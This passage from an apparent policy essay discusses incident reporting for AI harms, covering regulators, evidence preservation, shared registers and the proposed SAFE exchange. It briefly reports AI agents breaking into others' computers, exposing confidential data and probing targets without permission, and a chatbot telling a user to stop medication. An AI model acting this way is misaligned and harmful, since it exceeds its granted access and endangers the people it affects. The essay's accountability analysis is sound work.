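There is some evidence that reporting to an authority changes how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a study of American states that made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. Consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. But some laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies didn't report thefts even when the thieves had taken the key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A rule that covers only harm a chatbot has been proved to cause could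 give developers a similar loophole.

A regulator's involvement doesn't guarantee honest answers. When American carmakers faced vague rules about which safety documents to hand over, some denied that defects existed and gave misleading replies. One later recalled its cars for the fault the regulator had identified.

The regulator may also receive the same case from both the monitor and the developer. Having both reports is useful if the regulator can tell that they concern the same person. In aviation, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in a federal database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and added information to another 7% that others had already filed. The monitor should ask the developer to quote the monitor's report number to the AI Office, because the official figures could otherwise count the paramedic twice.

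Fixing a system quickly can destroy evidence of what caused the harm. Article 73 of the EU AI Act forbids a company investigating a high-risk system to alter it in a way that could affect later assessment of the cause, unless the company tells the authorities first. The rule wouldn't cover the paramedic's chatbot, but changing the chatbot could destroy evidence too. If it is telling people to stop taking their medication, the developer should change it at once and keep a copy of the old version. The monitor could ask for that in its letter.

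The developer needs the technical details, while the regulator mainly needs the summary, the number of similar cases and, a month later, an account of how the developer responded. If the sister agrees to only one recipient, the monitor can't use this route.

### A shared register

With a register, the monitor could file the report once and show each reader a suitable level of detail. The public might see only that someone using a chatbot developed delusions and went into hospital. Every developer could read how the chatbot behaved and test its own product. A regulator could also see which company was involved and how it had replied. The monitor would keep the sister's contact details private, along with the 400 pages if it had them.

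Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a central organisation that would sort reports of AI flaws and coordinate the response. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress create a national reporting system, partly because existing databases are better suited to public accountability than to government use. Combining current reporting channels would take work because, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, they use incompatible categories of harm and different sharing rules.

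Companies made the most developed proposal of 2026, a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published on 4 August. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The draft invites AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Governments could join only as "non-controlling observers".

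SAFE would cover security failures, especially by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report when an AI system breaks into someone else's computers, exposes confidential information or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report some near misses. Operators would still be expected to report an incident if the AI system believed it was in a simulation.

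Members would have to preserve the prompts, the record of what the agent did, the tools it used, and its permissions and credentials. They would also have to meet several deadlines:

- Within 72 hours, they would tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
- Within four business days, they would send SAFE a confidential first report.
- Within 30 days, they would publish a preliminary account, where appropriate.
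- Within 90 days, they would give an update on the fix.

The paramedic's case wouldn't qualify, because nobody's computer security failed. But the deadlines would work well for harm to people, as would a duty to preserve the model version and settings after a serious report.

The draft offers companies no legal protection for what they disclose. Axios reports that the alliance is relying on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing information, and an Nvidia executive said there had been very little resistance. Companies can agree with a draft more easily than they can admit a failure, so the limited resistance doesn't show how many would report once the system was running.

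Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and a pilot who once reported his own mistake to NASA, argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that although the alliance's SAFE is modelled on NASA's system, it has no public, non-commercial intermediary. In his view, the organisations that run SAFE would define what counts as an incident and what the public learns, so a company's embarrassment could be treated as a risk to public safety.

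Accascina would give bodies such as the OECD a say in the categories and tests and a role in spreading the lessons, but he doesn't want governments to take over. These bodies would have no veto and no access to individual reports, which would stay confidential. The lessons would be public unless someone could justify a narrow, temporary exception. The company involved could correct errors but couldn't decide alone whether publication was safe.

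In the comments, a reader named Justin Philip Flores argued that lawmakers are unlikely to offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get for reporting. Flores added that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray off course even if the pilot doesn't report it, while the public learns about an AI company's failures only when the company chooses to disclose them. Given these differences, Flores asked what SAFE could offer. Accascina replied that it would at least provide "a common system of record, rather than no system at all".

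That is a fair defence of starting with an imperfect register, but it doesn't answer Flores's point about visibility. Companies can't record failures they haven't noticed, and they may omit some that they have noticed. Relatives and other outsiders see some of what companies miss, so a register for harm to people would need to let monitors add cases that no company had reported. It should also let the developer reply to an entry but not delete it.
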